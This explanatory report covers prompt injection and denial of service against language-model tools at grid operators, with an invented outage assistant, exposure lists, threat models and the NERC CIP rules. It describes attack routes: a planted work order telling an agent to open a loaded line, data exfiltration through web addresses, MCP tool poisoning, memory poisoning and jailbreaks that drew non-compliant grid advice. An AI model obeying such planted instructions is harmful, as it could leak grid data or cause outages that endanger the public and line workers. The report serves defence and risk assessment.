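# Prompt injection and denial of service against AI tools in energy grid operations

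## Grid control rooms, their AI tools and the two attacks

Prompt injection and denial of service are two ways to attack the language-model tools that electricity grid operators have begun to use in and around their control rooms. A language model is a program, like the one behind ChatGPT, that learns patterns from a large amount of text and then writes text in reply to its input. Prompt injection is text that makes such a model follow an attacker's instructions instead of those of its developer or user. A denial-of-service attack makes a system unavailable to its legitimate users, or too slow for them to use. An attacker can attempt either without breaking into the equipment that runs the grid, sometimes just by writing part of what the tool reads, such as a maintenance ticket that an assistant will later summarise for an operator.

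### What a control room does

The grid stores very little energy, so generation has to match demand every second. When generation falls short, the frequency of the alternating current (60 hertz in North America, 50 in Europe) drops. If it drops too far, generators start disconnecting to protect themselves, which worsens the shortage. Texas came close to this in February 2021. *Generative AI for Grid Operations* (Kroposki, 2025) puts demand during that cold spell at 69 gigawatts, compared with a typical winter peak of 57 and an extreme one of 67. Operators had to cut off millions of customers to keep the rest of the system running.

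*Prompts of Large Language Model for Commanding Power Grid Operation* (Dong, Zhu and Chung, 2023) describes the desks of a control room, based on a handbook by ISO New England, a grid operator in the north-eastern United States. Crews alternate in shifts of 8 or 12 hours. A forecaster draws up the operating plan from expected demand. The load desk corrects the dispatch instructions (the orders that tell power plants how much to produce) when conditions differ from the plan. Other desks ask plants what they can deliver, work out what would happen if any of hundreds or thousands of components failed, and agree power transfers with neighbouring grids. A supervisor oversees all the desks.

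Control room staff get most of their information from two systems. SCADA, short for supervisory control and data acquisition, collects measurements from substations and plants every few seconds and sends back commands, such as an order to open a circuit breaker. The energy management system (EMS) turns these measurements into information operators can use for planning. Because meters are noisy and some readings never arrive, the EMS computes a state estimate, the best available picture of voltages and flows across the grid. The usual method finds the state x that minimises the sum of (zᵢ − hᵢ(x))² / σᵢ², where zᵢ is the reading of meter i, hᵢ(x) is the reading expected from that meter if the grid were in state x, and σᵢ is the meter's typical error. A reading that fits the final estimate badly probably comes from a faulty meter. The EMS then uses the estimate to test failures one at a time,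 for example by checking whether neighbouring lines would overload if one line tripped.

When something goes wrong, experienced operators tend to work by recognition. Kroposki describes the sequence: they see the alarms, recall a similar case, check the idea with a study or simulation, and then redispatch generation or issue switching instructions. This is also when they most need help. Kroposki describes alarm floods on the scale of 1,000 alarms an hour, which ordinary bad weather can set off. Mylonas, Foti and Varvarigos (2026), in *A Governance-Aware Large Language Model Orchestrated Agentic Digital Twin*, add that operators have to move between several interfaces under time pressure while choosing data and running simulations.

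SCADA and the EMS are operational technology (OT), the computers and networks that monitor and control physical equipment, as opposed to office IT. In an office, confidentiality often comes first, and the security team may shut down a server to contain a leak. Doing that in a control room is much riskier, because demand keeps changing while operators can't see the grid, and a breaker that closes at the wrong moment can kill someone working on the line. OT therefore usually ranks availability and safety above confidentiality. In Utility Analytics Institute's *Large Language Models*, analysts at ComEd, the Chicago utility, start from similar priorities: reliable delivery and the safety of the public and the workforce. Confidentiality still matters, because an attacker could use a detailed network model to identify the most important lines, but an AI assistant that protects this data also has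 to keep working during a storm to be of use to operators.

### Kinds of AI tool

The energy industry has long used machine learning. *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning* (2025), a white paper from the Texas grid operator ERCOT, surveys its uses in operations and planning. Larson (2026), in *NextEra, Santee Cooper Point to Real Dollar Savings From AI Deployments*, reports savings of $20 million from dispatch optimisation and up to $100,000 an hour from forecasting at two US power companies. Forecasting and dispatch mostly use numerical models, which aren't vulnerable to prompt injection because their inputs are numbers rather than text. Tools built on language models can follow instructions planted in the text they read, and the harm an attack on such a tool can do depends largely on what the tool is able to do.

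The simplest AI tools answer questions. ChatGrid, from Pacific Northwest National Laboratory, lets users ask about grid data in ordinary language and see the results drawn on a display. Many such assistants use retrieval-augmented generation, in which software searches a store of documents for relevant passages and adds them to the model's input so the model can base its answer on them and cite them. This reduces invented answers, but it also means that whoever wrote those passages has written part of the model's input.

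Some tools sort messages or alarms. Mylonas and colleagues describe aLLarMa, a research system that interprets alarms using a graph of how pieces of equipment relate to each other. The ComEd analysts would use AI for the simpler task of sorting calls, voicemails, trouble reports and tickets into outage classes and then extracting the location, problem and time.

An agent is a language model that works in steps and can issue tool calls, which are structured requests to other software, such as "run this power-flow study". GridMind, another research system, connects agents to conventional solvers that find the cheapest safe generator settings and test the grid against failures. The model chooses what to request from the solvers and explains the results they calculate. eGridGPT, from the National Laboratory of the Rockies (formerly the National Renewable Energy Laboratory), joins a language model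 to a simulated copy of the grid. Kroposki lists automating outage studies among its uses, at 1,000 scenarios in 30 minutes.

Finally, some agents propose actions on the grid itself. Grid-Agent looks for ways to clear violations such as an overloaded line, and GAIA works on dispatch. *TwinGridShield* (Rafy, 2026) lists GridMind, Grid-Agent and GAIA as executing actions, and ChatGrid as not executing them. However, Mylonas and colleagues report that GridMind ran on standard test networks, not on operational measurements, and that GAIA does not call tools at all, which is hard to reconcile with Rafy's entry for GAIA. Neither paper describes any of these systems as controlling live equipment.

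One product can combine all these abilities. Kroposki shows a mock exchange with SEA-IT, an alarm tool from the eGridGPT project. The tool detects that measurements from several substations have stopped and offers to restart the communication link. It offers to rerun the power flow because lines are overloading, and then to redispatch generation (change what power plants produce) because frequency is falling, each time with a yes-or-no prompt for the operator. It also warns that an energy emergency may be near and brings up the relevant procedure.

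### What operators and utilities actually run

The best-documented case at a grid operator is the California Independent System Operator (CAISO), which runs most of California's grid. Owners of power lines and plants must ask before they take equipment out of service, and someone has to check every request. Khuhro reports in *Generative and Agentic AI in Grid Operations* that the wider western region CAISO also coordinates has more than 500 new generation requests and 200 transmission requests a day, with about 3,000 outages active at any moment, and that each day of outages takes about 40 hours of analysts' time.

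In 2025 two CAISO staff described a pilot to relieve this work with Genie, a tool from the software company OATI. Abdul-Rahman and Gopinathan explain in *Exploring AI to support smarter grid management* that Genie should flag anomalies in new requests, identify the transmission paths that an outage affects, and recommend next steps based on procedures and similar past events. Operators decide whether to follow its suggestions. Latitude Media's *Under the hood of CAISO's AI outage management pilot* reports that OATI first met more than 200 CAISO staff to learn which parts of the work were difficult, then trained the models on past outages, internal dictionaries and operating procedures.

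By the summer of 2026 the tool was live in production, according to Khuhro, a senior vice president at its vendor, OATI. Khuhro says one agent goes through more than 500 next-day requests each night in under eight minutes, another answers questions about procedures with citations, and a third watches critical outages and raises alerts, while reviewers make the final decisions. CAISO's *2025 Year in Review* still calls the project a pilot. Both could be true, since the vendor's account is later and draws on a conference panel at which a CAISO adviser presented the work, but it would be good to have CAISO itself confirm that the tool is in production. Either way, the tool reads requests that other companies write, and Stewart, Yockey and colleagues (2025) note in *Adoption of AI in the Utility T&D Sector*, a report from Idaho National Laboratory, that some of that material is free-form text.

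Elsewhere, language models are mostly used for work less directly tied to grid control. Stewart and colleagues found in September 2025 that US utilities used generative AI mainly for business tasks, such as customer chat and drafting documents. The tools below come closest to operations.

| Tool and owner | What it does | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Orca, Southern California Edison | Answers engineers' questions from telecom manuals and data, and helps with trouble tickets, for the utility's communications network | In use, according to Stewart and colleagues |
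| VoltWrite, Dairyland Power Cooperative | Private generative AI platform; one use is support for field inspectors at remote sites | Introduced in March 2025 and on offer to other rural cooperatives, according to Stewart and colleagues |
| Outage-message tools, ComEd | Sort reports and extract details | In development, according to the undated Utility Analytics Institute paper |
| eGridGPT and SEA-IT, National Laboratory of the Rockies | Explain alarms, run simulations, suggest actions | Research, with federal funding |

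*AVEVA PI System + AI* (Choi, 2025) described eGridGPT as a "proof of concept" in April 2025. Choi's later presentation, *Control Room of the Future*, shows SEA-IT running on a model housed on the laboratory's own premises. More such tools are likely to follow, as the US Department of Energy is paying for AI tools to support operators in real time (Larson, 2026, *AI Is Usually Cast as a Grid Burden*). New York's regulators see new risks to critical infrastructure in utilities' use of AI (Walton, 2026, *New York audits utility AI use, cites risk in ‘growing dependency’*), which includes inspections, outage modelling and customer service (King, 2026, *New York to begin monitoring utilities' use of AI*).

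### Prompt injection

In direct prompt injection, the attacker types hostile text into the tool, perhaps through a public chat window or a stolen staff login. In indirect prompt injection, the attacker places the text in content that the tool reads while working, such as a ticket, a document or a web page. The user plays no part in the attack and may never see the text. Rafy lists places in a control centre where this text could appear: equipment descriptions, vendor documents, tickets, alarm annotations, and records from which an assistant retrieves passages. Rafy's example is a tampered work order containing an instruction for an agent to open a heavily loaded line to clear a diagnostic code. The resulting command would be well formed, but it could cut off part of the network or overload the remaining lines.

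Older control software does not have this weakness because SCADA protocols use different types of message for measurements and commands. The receiving software never treats a measurement as a command, so no number a meter reports can open a breaker.

A language model has no such partition. The developer writes standing instructions, the user adds a question, and the surrounding software adds the retrieved ticket and the results of any tool calls. The model receives all of this as one sequence of tokens, each roughly a short word or part of one, and computes every next token from the whole sequence before it. Developers put markers between the parts, and training makes a model more likely to give the developer's text priority over a document's. But the markers are tokens too, and the priority is a tendency learned from examples, so nothing in the computation stops a sentence in a ticket from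 working as an instruction. Rafy calls the separation of data from instructions unresolved for as long as both arrive as tokens.

Prompt injection is a worse problem in grid operations than it might be elsewhere, because so many grid documents consist of instructions. A switching procedure, for example, lists steps such as opening a breaker, grounding a line and then calling the control desk. An assistant that ignored every instruction in its documents would be useless, so it has to pass on some and disregard others, and an attacker can write malicious ones in the same style as the procedure.

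### Denial of service

*Applying Large Language Models to Power Systems* (Ruan, Liang and colleagues, 2023) describes two routes to denial of service. An attacker can flood the model with requests until its computers have no capacity left, or send a few requests so long or complicated that each one takes a great deal of computation. The second route works well against language models because the computation grows with the number of tokens the model reads and writes, and an agent may take many steps to handle a single request.

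How much this matters depends on how much operators rely on the tool, since the EMS and SCADA keep running when a chat assistant stops. Ruan and colleagues worry about an emergency in which operators who are used to asking the model get a late answer or none at all. They add that an attacker might stall the tool to distract operators from something else. A storm can cause the same problem without an attacker if the flood of alarms that makes the tool useful also overloads it.

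### Two neighbouring attacks

Jailbreaking is easy to confuse with prompt injection. In a jailbreak, the user is the attacker and writes prompts to get the model to produce something its maker's rules forbid. A hostile user can also type a direct injection, but this targets the instructions of one application rather than the safety rules the maker trained into the model. The distinction matters in a control room because vetting staff helps against jailbreaks but does little against indirect injection, which deceives the user.

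False data injection is a different attack from prompt injection, despite the similar name. It usually targets the state estimate. An attacker who changes one meter reading will probably leave a visible misfit in the calculation above. But an attacker who changes several readings so that they agree with another plausible state can keep the misfits small, and the EMS then accepts a false picture of the grid. The attack doesn't require a language model and carries no instructions, though an AI tool downstream may report the false numbers without altering them.

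Ruan and colleagues point out that false data attacks, which researchers have studied since 2009, rest on the strong assumption that the attacker knows at least part of the grid's current operating condition. An AI assistant that answers an intruder's questions about loads and control strategies could supply that knowledge.

### Attacks on record

A search of public sources up to early December 2026 found no reported prompt injection or denial-of-service attack on an AI tool at a grid operator or electric utility. The existing evidence comes from laboratory research. Georgia Tech's *GT Cybersecurity Expert Helping to Chart the Future of AI* (2026) describes several studies in which Saman Zonouz's group tricked AI systems with false or manipulated data, but mentions no attack on a working utility. Outside the power sector, Rafy cites research in which Greshake and colleagues compromised applications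 built on language models through the text those applications retrieved.

The lack of reported attacks is only weak evidence of safety. Few of these tools have been close to operations for long, so there has been little to attack. Utilities might also fail to notice an attack. An expert quoted in *Utilities turn to AI to manage rising power demand — from AI* (Wilden, 2026) thinks most utilities could not work out afterwards what an AI system had read, what it had done, or why. If that is right, an operator who acted on a planted sentence in a ticket might put it down to an ordinary model error, and no one would report an attack.

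## Listing what the tool reads, knows and can do

A defender can't choose protections for an AI tool without knowing what an attacker could feed it and what the tool could then do. CISA's *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), which the US cybersecurity agency wrote with partners in six other countries, advises operators to keep an inventory of AI components and of whatever relies on them. An exposure list goes further and covers the text, data and connections of one particular tool. The team that runs the tool can draw it up in five steps:

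1. List every input, and next to each one everybody who could write to it.
2. List the data the tool can reach, including data its job doesn't require.
3. List its tool calls and outgoing connections, including those that only fetch something.
4. For each entry, state what happens if the tool is wrong, leaks data or stops.
5. Remove combinations of inputs, data and actions that the job doesn't need.

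The first step is easy to get wrong because machine-generated records look safe even when outsiders can write to them. *Poisoning the Watchtower* (2026) considers an assistant that reads a security team's logs. The attacker has no login and no access to the internal network, so they cannot open the logs. But they can send traffic to a public server, and the logs record that traffic, which the assistant later reads.

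For the second step, CISA separates engineering data from short-lived measurements. Network diagrams, asset inventories and schematics stay useful to an attacker for years, while a voltage reading goes out of date quickly. However, a model trained on such readings may retain them for much longer, so the list should also record whether a supplier trains models on the operator's data.

The third step has to include connections that don't appear to send data out. When software opens a web page or loads an image, it sends the address to the hosting server, and a model that writes the address can put grid data in it.

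### An example assistant

In an invented example, engineers at a transmission operator, a company that runs high-voltage lines, use an assistant to prepare planned outages. The assistant reads alarms copied from SCADA, outage tickets, and vendor bulletins warning of equipment faults. It queries the network model, which holds the grid's lines, connections and limits. It then drafts switching requests for the control room to open and close particular breakers so that a crew can work safely. An engineer reviews every draft, and the assistant has no connection that would let it operate a breaker.

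In the original design, the assistant also opens web links in bulletins and posts replies to tickets, because both save the engineers time. Its exposure list looks like this:

| Entry | Who could write to it or receive it | What could go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Reads: alarms and their annotations | Control-room staff, substation engineers, suppliers who name devices | A summary leaves out an urgent alarm |
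| Reads: outage tickets | Field crews, contractors, plant owners, anyone with a stolen portal login | A draft isolates the wrong line |
| Reads: vendor bulletins | Equipment makers, anyone who forges their email or alters their website | Planted text steers the rest of the session |
| Reads: transformer readings from the maker's cloud | The maker, its hosting company, an intruder at either | A false reading hides a fault or suggests one |
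| Reads: a connector's descriptions of its functions | Whoever supplies or updates the connector | Planted text steers every session |
| Knows: network model and study results | The operator's planners | A leak reveals which lines matter most |
| Knows: past tickets and procedures | Staff and contractors | A leak reveals when equipment is out of service |
| Can do: open web links | Any web server | Grid data leaves in the address |
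| Can do: reply to tickets | Whoever filed the ticket | Grid data leaves in the reply |
| Can do: draft switching requests | The reviewing engineer | The engineer approves a harmful step |

The list also needs an entry for the assistant as a whole. If it stops, the engineers have to read the tickets themselves. They can probably manage on a quiet day, but with a workload like CAISO's, a team that had cut staff after buying such a tool would soon have a backlog.

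### Why the combination is dangerous

Most of these entries look acceptable on their own but can be dangerous together in the same session. Willison (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, names three capabilities that together let an attacker steal data: access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and a way to communicate externally. The example assistant has all three. Text planted in a bulletin could direct it to look up the most heavily loaded lines and then send the answer to the attacker by opening a web address that contains it. This theft would fail if the assistant never read the bulletin, couldn't query the network model or had no way to send anything out.

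Willison, a software developer who coined the term prompt injection, describes a real case on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. A connector for the site could read both private projects and problem reports that anyone can file, and it could publish changes, so one tool supplied the whole combination. Vendors have usually fixed such flaws by blocking the route by which data could leave. A company that builds an assistant from several suppliers' tools can recreate the problem even when no single tool has it, and then no vendor can fix it.

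Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) extends the principle from stealing data to taking actions. Within one session, an agent should have at most two of these properties: it processes untrustworthy inputs, it has access to sensitive systems or private data, and it can change state or communicate externally. An agent that needs all three should be supervised, usually by a person who approves its actions. The ability to change state matters a great deal for a grid operator because an agent that could switch equipment could cause an outage without sending out any data.

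The idea is older than language-model agents. Meta adapted it partly from a rule for the Chromium web browser. Willison (2025), in *Chromium Docs*, recounts that the rule dates from 2019 and that under it programmers should avoid combining untrustworthy inputs, an unsafe programming language and high privilege. Both rules are based on the assumption that some hostile input will get through, and they limit what it can do. That assumption seems right here, as Meta and Willison agree that nobody can yet reliably detect prompt injection.

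### Two changes to the example

To keep the assistant from sending data outside the operator's systems, engineers download any documents a bulletin links to themselves, and staff post the replies to tickets. The assistant's display shows plain text, without images or live links. The outage system also has to keep each draft internal until an engineer approves it, because data could leave in a draft that a contractor can open. Planted text could still make the assistant look up heavily loaded lines, but the answer would stay on the operator's systems.

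The other change moves the bulletins into a separate session. A second copy of the model reads each bulletin, without access to the network model, the tickets or the drafting function. It fills in a form with the equipment type, the model number and an urgency level from a fixed list. Ordinary software then discards any model number that isn't in the operator's asset register and passes the rest to the main assistant. The form can't include a free-text summary, because a planted sentence could reach the main assistant through it.

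These changes remove two of the three actions and keep bulletin text out of the session that can query the network model, though the engineers lose some convenience. Contractors still write tickets, the assistant still reads the network model, and a draft still changes a record in the outage system. Under Meta's rule, the assistant therefore still needs a person to approve each request, however good its drafts become.

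### What the combination rule misses

Denial of service doesn't require any of these combinations. An attacker who can submit tickets can try to overload the assistant even if it has no access to secrets and can't take actions, so a tool that satisfies Meta's rule may be just as easy to stop as one that breaks it. This is a large gap for a control room, so the exposure list has to record separately what happens when the tool stops.

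The rule also does not cover wrong answers. Meta treats misinformation in an agent's reply as one of the less serious results of prompt injection. That may be fair for a travel assistant, but it is doubtful in a control room. A false label or incomplete summary from the log-reading assistant in *Poisoning the Watchtower* can delay the response to an intrusion, even though the assistant cannot call tools. If the example assistant left out a ticket's warning that a parallel line was already out of service, an engineer might approve a request that overloaded the remaining lines.

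It can also be difficult to decide which systems count as sensitive. In *New prompt injection papers*, Willison (2025) welcomed Meta's rule but objected that its diagram labelled the combination of untrusted input and the power to change state as "safe", even though it can do harm without any private data. Mick Ayzenberg of Meta replied that the rule treats every system that matters as sensitive, whether or not it holds private data, and Meta changed the label to "lower risk". A grid operator should adopt Ayzenberg's reading and count the switching system as sensitive even if everything in it is public.

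If the assistant has a memory, counting properties session by session leaves another gap. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (Chu, 2026) describes how a hostile document can alter an agent's long-term memory and affect an unrelated session weeks later. One attack in the survey, MINJA, planted false memories through ordinary queries with a 98.2% success rate. Notes that the assistant saves for itself therefore belong on the list of inputs, and anyone who could influence an earlier session counts as a writer of those notes.

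Finally, the rule relies on human approval, and Meta concedes that users may confirm a warning without reading it. The reviewing engineer in the example is an important protection, but offers less protection when tired and faced with 60 drafts to check.

### Where the attacker might stand

Published threat models differ in what the attacker can write, know and see. The closest to a control room is in *NRT-Bench* (Lee, Choi and colleagues, 2026), which simulates a nuclear plant operated by a team of language-model agents. Attackers sometimes drive the plant past a safety limit. They can send messages as an outsider, by posing as management or maintenance staff, as a supplier issuing advisories or draft procedures, or through a compromised companion agent that the operators consult. The threat model excludes attackers with genuine operator credentials and attacks on a hosted model service,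 so anyone who relied on it alone would overlook dishonest staff and much of denial of service.

A member of the public has the least access. Li, Yang and Sun (2024), in *Risks of Practicing Large Language Models in Smart Grid*, assume an outsider who can alter text arriving through a public channel, such as customers' reports, but can't see the model's output. The outsider knows roughly what the tool is for, perhaps from a news article or the utility's privacy policy. By contrast, the attackers in NRT-Bench get a summary of what happened after each message and can adjust the next one, for up to ten turns. In the example, automatic replies to tickets would give an outsider some of that feedback, which is another reason to remove them.

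Impersonating an insider helps an attacker because language models, like people, may give more weight to a message that seems to come from a manager. The difficulty depends on how the operator checks senders. Messages in NRT-Bench carry a signature, and the attacker doesn't know any valid signatures. Impersonation would be easier through a ticket portal that accepts ordinary email without checking the sender.

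A companion agent is another AI tool whose output the assistant reads. An attacker may be able to influence it without breaking into it. *Beyond Single-Model Injection* (2026) assumes that the attacker controls only some content that one agent in a group reads. The agents then pass the planted instructions to each other in messages, and this route succeeded 31% of the time. A member of the public can therefore be in the same position as a compromised companion agent. The separate bulletin reader in the example is also a companion agent, so the main assistant should treat its form as untrusted.

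Authorised users can both ask questions and read the answers. Li and colleagues consider someone who gets a control-centre assistant to reveal raw data when it should give only totals. They regard this mainly as an insider threat, but add that a customer chatbot connected to the wrong data would give outsiders the same opportunity. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) points out that a credential can give access to a system without establishing which actions the user has authorised. If the example assistant has its own account with access to the entire network model, a junior engineer may be able to use it to get data that the engineer's own account can't open.

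### Connectors and their suppliers

A compromised supplier can send the assistant malicious instructions through software as well as bulletins. Many agents now use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard that Anthropic introduced in November 2024 for connecting language models to tools and data. An MCP server is a program that offers functions, such as running a power-flow study. When an assistant connects, the server sends the name, description and expected inputs of each function, and the assistant's software adds them to the model's input. Huang, Huang and colleagues (2026) explain in *Model Context Protocol Threat Modeling and Analyzing Vulnerabilities to Prompt Injection* that a malicious supplier can put instructions in those descriptions, an attack known as tool poisoning. This form of indirect prompt injection can take effect before anyone has filed a ticket.

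Inspecting the server's code may not reveal the attack. *Aligning Tool Descriptions and Implementations to Detect Prompt Injections in LLM Agents* (2026) assumes an attacker who alters only the description and leaves the code harmless. The assistant's own software often fails to catch the attack too. Five of the seven MCP clients that Huang and colleagues tested did not automatically check the descriptions they received. Some approval windows also made users scroll sideways to see everything a function was about to send.

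A supplier can also change a connector after the operator has approved it. Gaire, Gyawali and colleagues (2025), in *Systematization of Knowledge*, list such changes among the main risks of MCP. *Securing AI Agents in Cyber-Physical Systems* (2026) cites a real case in which an update to an email connector secretly copied every message to an attacker. An exposure list should therefore give the exact version of each connector, and the operator should review its entry before installing an update.

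Where the server runs also matters. *A First Measurement Study on Authentication Security in Real-World Remote MCP Servers* (2026) distinguishes a local server, which runs on the same machine as the assistant, from a remote one, which needs the same login checks and encryption as any web service. Running a server locally avoids exposing it to the network but does not protect against a poisoned description.

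Grid researchers are already building these connectors. Picault and Goubet (2026), in *Orchestrating Power Grid Studies with Multi-Agent AI and MCP Servers*, present one from RTE, the French transmission operator, with 34 functions for grid studies. Sixteen inspect, change or manage parts of a network model. Another group can load a network from a web address, which belongs on the list as both an input and an outgoing connection. They recommend matching the available functions to each user's role, so that operations staff can't make structural changes meant for planners. *Grid-Orch* (2026) offers 36 simulation functions and also gives the model access to the circuit files themselves, which is convenient but means any successful injection could reach the full layout.

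Etingov and Biswas (2026), in *Skill-Based AI Agents for Power-System Studies*, connect agents to PSS®E, a widely used commercial simulator, and let them run Python programs and operating-system commands. Such an agent can attempt any connection its computer permits, so the list has to start from what the computer and its network allow. Listing only the agent's named functions would miss most of the exposure. These three systems run studies and don't operate live equipment, so an attack would more likely spoil a study or leak a grid model than open a breaker. Even so, NSA warns in *Model Context Protocol (MCP)* (2026) that MCP has gaps that users must close before relying on it in security-critical environments.

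### Readings that pass through a vendor's cloud

Some equipment data reaches the operator through the manufacturer. In the example, a monitor on each transformer sends temperatures to its maker's cloud service, and the assistant collects them from there. The maker, the company hosting the service and anyone who breaks into either can alter what the assistant receives. The device names, status messages and maintenance advice sent with the temperatures can carry instructions, though the temperatures themselves can't. A false temperature could cause errors both in the assistant and in an action gate that uses the same reading to check a proposed step. If the cloud service fails, the readings stop even though the transformer and its monitor still work.

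CISA says that some OT devices now have built-in AI that may need an internet connection. It recommends that operators settle in the contract where the supplier hosts its models, whether the product can run on the operator's premises without constant access to the cloud, and how to switch off its AI features. CISA also encourages operators to push data out of the OT network to AI systems without giving those systems lasting access back in. If the example operator copies its alarms out this way, an intruder who takes over the assistant gets the copies but no path to SCADA. Text planted in an alarm annotation will still reach the assistant with the copy.

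## Which security rules apply to the tool

The rules that cover an AI tool depend mostly on what it can do to the grid, what data it holds and who supplies it, which are all facts already in its exposure list. In North America, the main binding security rules are the Critical Infrastructure Protection (CIP) standards. The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC) writes them, and the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) approves them for the United States. The standards protect the Bulk Electric System (BES), roughly the plants and lines connected at 100 kilovolts or more, so a tool that sorts a local utility's outage calls will usually fall outside them.

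### The 15-minute test

Most CIP duties depend on whether a system contains a BES Cyber Asset. Under NERC's definition, a programmable device qualifies if making it unavailable, degrading it or misusing it would harm grid equipment within 15 minutes of the device being needed or going wrong, and if losing that equipment would affect the reliable operation of the BES. A device can qualify even if the grid equipment has a backup. The definition doesn't mention AI, but it covers the effects of both attacks, because denial of service makes a tool unavailable or degraded and prompt injection is a way of misusing it.

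The outcome for the example assistant depends on how the operator uses it:

| Version of the assistant | Effect of an attack | Likely result of the test |
|---|---|---|
| Drafts switching requests for outages days ahead | Engineers go back to reading tickets, or have to catch a bad draft | Not a BES Cyber Asset |
| Summarises live alarms for control-room operators | An operator acts on a wrong summary within minutes | Unclear |
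| Opens and closes breakers itself | A planted instruction takes a line out of service at once | BES Cyber Asset |

The alarm summariser is the hard case. The definition makes no exception for systems that act through a person, so having a person read the summaries doesn't by itself exempt the tool. An operator could argue that losing the summary does no harm because the original alarms stay visible in SCADA. That argument gets weaker as staff stop looking at the originals, so the operator should write down its reasoning and revisit it as working habits change.

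A tool that passes the test becomes part of a BES Cyber System, which the operator must rate as high, medium or low impact. Most of these systems are low impact and have fewer requirements, according to the Federal Register (2026). Operators can rate a system too low when it serves several sites. Ampyx Cyber's *FERC 2026 CIP Audit Findings*, a consultancy's account of the latest federal audits, describes affiliates and contractors that controlled several companies' power plants from one place. Each company had rated its own systems low impact, although together they met the criteria for medium. An AI agent that a vendor runs for many plants could lead to the same mistake.

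Even the outage-drafting version can come under CIP if someone installs it on the same protected network as a medium- or high-impact system. A device on that network becomes a Protected Cyber Asset and must meet many of the same requirements as the system. The example operator copies data out to a separate network for security, which also keeps the assistant out of this category.

A tool that falls outside CIP can still give advice that breaks NERC standards. In *Evaluating Jailbreaking Vulnerabilities in LLMs Deployed as Assistants for Smart Grid Operations*, Hammadia, Rea and colleagues (2026) got older models to give such advice in about a third of attempts. The attacker in these tests was an authorised user.

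### Rules on what the tool knows

CIP separately protects BES Cyber System Information (BCSI), information about control systems that could help someone access or attack them. Barber (2026) explains in *Access Management for BES Cyber System Information* that isolated details, such as a single IP address or device name, don't count as BCSI. A diagram of how the control network is connected probably would. An assistant that isn't a BES Cyber Asset can still hold BCSI, so the operator has to check separately whether its data includes any.

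The two most relevant standards are CIP-011-3 and CIP-004-7, and Mejia confirms in *Grid Transformation* that both apply to BES Cyber System Information (BCSI) in the cloud. CIP-011-3 requires a programme for identifying BCSI and protecting its confidentiality. CIP-004-7 requires the operator to authorise access according to need, review it at least every 15 months, and remove it by the end of the day after someone leaves. An assistant that uses its own account to answer everyone can undermine these protections.

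Cloud storage is easier to bring within these rules than a cloud language model. A utility can encrypt stored files and keep the keys, so the hosting company's staff can't read them. A hosted model normally has to process the text unencrypted, so the utility depends on the provider's access controls and on the contract, including its terms on whether the provider may keep prompts or train on them.

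The network model in the example describes lines and limits instead of control computers, so much of it may not be BCSI. It may be critical energy infrastructure information, for which FERC has had separate rules since shortly after the attacks of September 11, 2001. An operator who checked only for BCSI could miss the data an attacker would most like to have. A joint petition published by ISO New England (2026) asks FERC to improve its protections for critical energy infrastructure information.

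### Access and suppliers

FERC staff discussed AI tools in their report on the 2026 CIP audits, released on October 13. According to Ampyx Cyber, auditors found the tools increasingly embedded in CIP-networked environments, with access generally under control but handled differently from one utility to another. The report calls the tools "super intelligence", though its examples are ChatGPT, Google Gemini and Microsoft 365 Copilot. It links them to the parts of CIP-004-7 on granting access, revoking it and protecting BCSI. As Ampyx Cyber's *AI Change Control and NERC CIP* points out, the report creates no new standard.

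CIP-004 is hard to apply to software agents because it normally requires a background check and training for anyone with access to a medium- or high-impact control system, and neither makes sense for an agent. The operator can apply the rule to the people who use and administer the agent, but must then decide whose authority the agent has when it acts on a request. Ampyx Cyber's *AI Change Management for Utilities* recommends asking where an agent can inherit a user's privileges or escalate them, and whether anyone logs its tool calls.

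CIP-013 covers suppliers of medium- and high-impact systems. The operator's purchasing plan must cover, among other things, notice of security incidents, disclosure of known vulnerabilities and checks that software is genuine. The standard doesn't say that a supplier must report a change in how a model responds. Third parties were already a concern before the 2026 audits. Troutman Energy Report's *FERC Staff Audit Report Identifies CIP Standard Compliance Risks in FY2025* (2025) lists due diligence on them among the lessons from the previous year.

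### Silent model updates

CIP-010-4 requires operators of medium- and high-impact systems to keep a baseline, which records each system's operating system or firmware, installed software, open network ports and security patches. Operators must authorise any change that departs from the baseline and check that it hasn't weakened certain security controls. This works for software on the operator's own machines, where a new version appears in the record.

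Suppose instead that the assistant sends its text to a model in a supplier's data centre, and the supplier replaces that model but keeps the product name. The operator's computers still have the same software, ports and patches, so the baseline shows no change. But the new model may follow planted instructions that the old one ignored, or leave out warnings that the old one included. Even if the operator noticed the replacement, the required checks might not show that the model now answers differently, because they cover security controls such as access and logging.

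Operators can manage model changes mostly by contract. The supplier agrees to fix the model version, give notice before replacing it, and keep the old version available while the operator repeats its tests. Ampyx Cyber suggests keeping a record of the model's identifier, version date, release notes, test results and the decision on whether to roll back. It also lists other changes that should reopen an approval, including new permissions, new data connections and the removal of a human approval step. Allowing a connector to submit requests as well as read them may matter more than a new model.

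A revision of the standards will loosen the link between change control and baselines. FERC's *Virtualization Reliability Standards* (2026), issued in March as Order No. 919, approved 11 revised CIP standards meant to accommodate virtual machines, which are software versions of computers that can move between servers. NERC said the revisions broaden change management "beyond a baseline-only configuration". That should help operators who host a model themselves, but it's less clear how operators would learn of a change inside a supplier's cloud.

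The revised standards aren't mandatory yet. Troutman Energy Report's *FERC Approves Virtualization CIP Reliability Standards and Definitions* (2026) gives a start date of April 1, 2028. However, NERC's plan sets the start at the first calendar quarter that is 24 months after the order took effect on May 26, 2026, which seems to mean July 1, 2028. Operators can adopt them early, 6, 12 or 18 months after the order took effect, and the first of those dates passed in late November 2026. Until an operator switches, the existing versions apply.

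NERC is also working on standards for cloud services. Morgan Lewis' *Rethinking CIP Compliance for Cloud and Emerging Technologies* (2026) describes a proposed "100-series" that would run alongside the current standards and be more flexible than they are. The draft keeps the 15-minute test but applies it to a new category of system that can exist entirely in the cloud. Alrich, in *Back to the “Definitions Wars”?*, supports keeping the test but objects that the draft relies on two undefined terms, "cyber service" and "system", and doubts that NERC or FERC will approve the series unless someone fixes this. A hosted model that can operate equipment would be an obvious candidate for the new category, so the wording matters to anyone planning to buy one.

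### The CISA principles

The principles that CISA and its partner agencies published in December 2025 are voluntary, but they are much more specific about AI than the CIP standards. The principles list prompt injection as a risk particular to AI systems. They also discuss lost availability and slow responses, but don't explain how an attacker might overload a language model.

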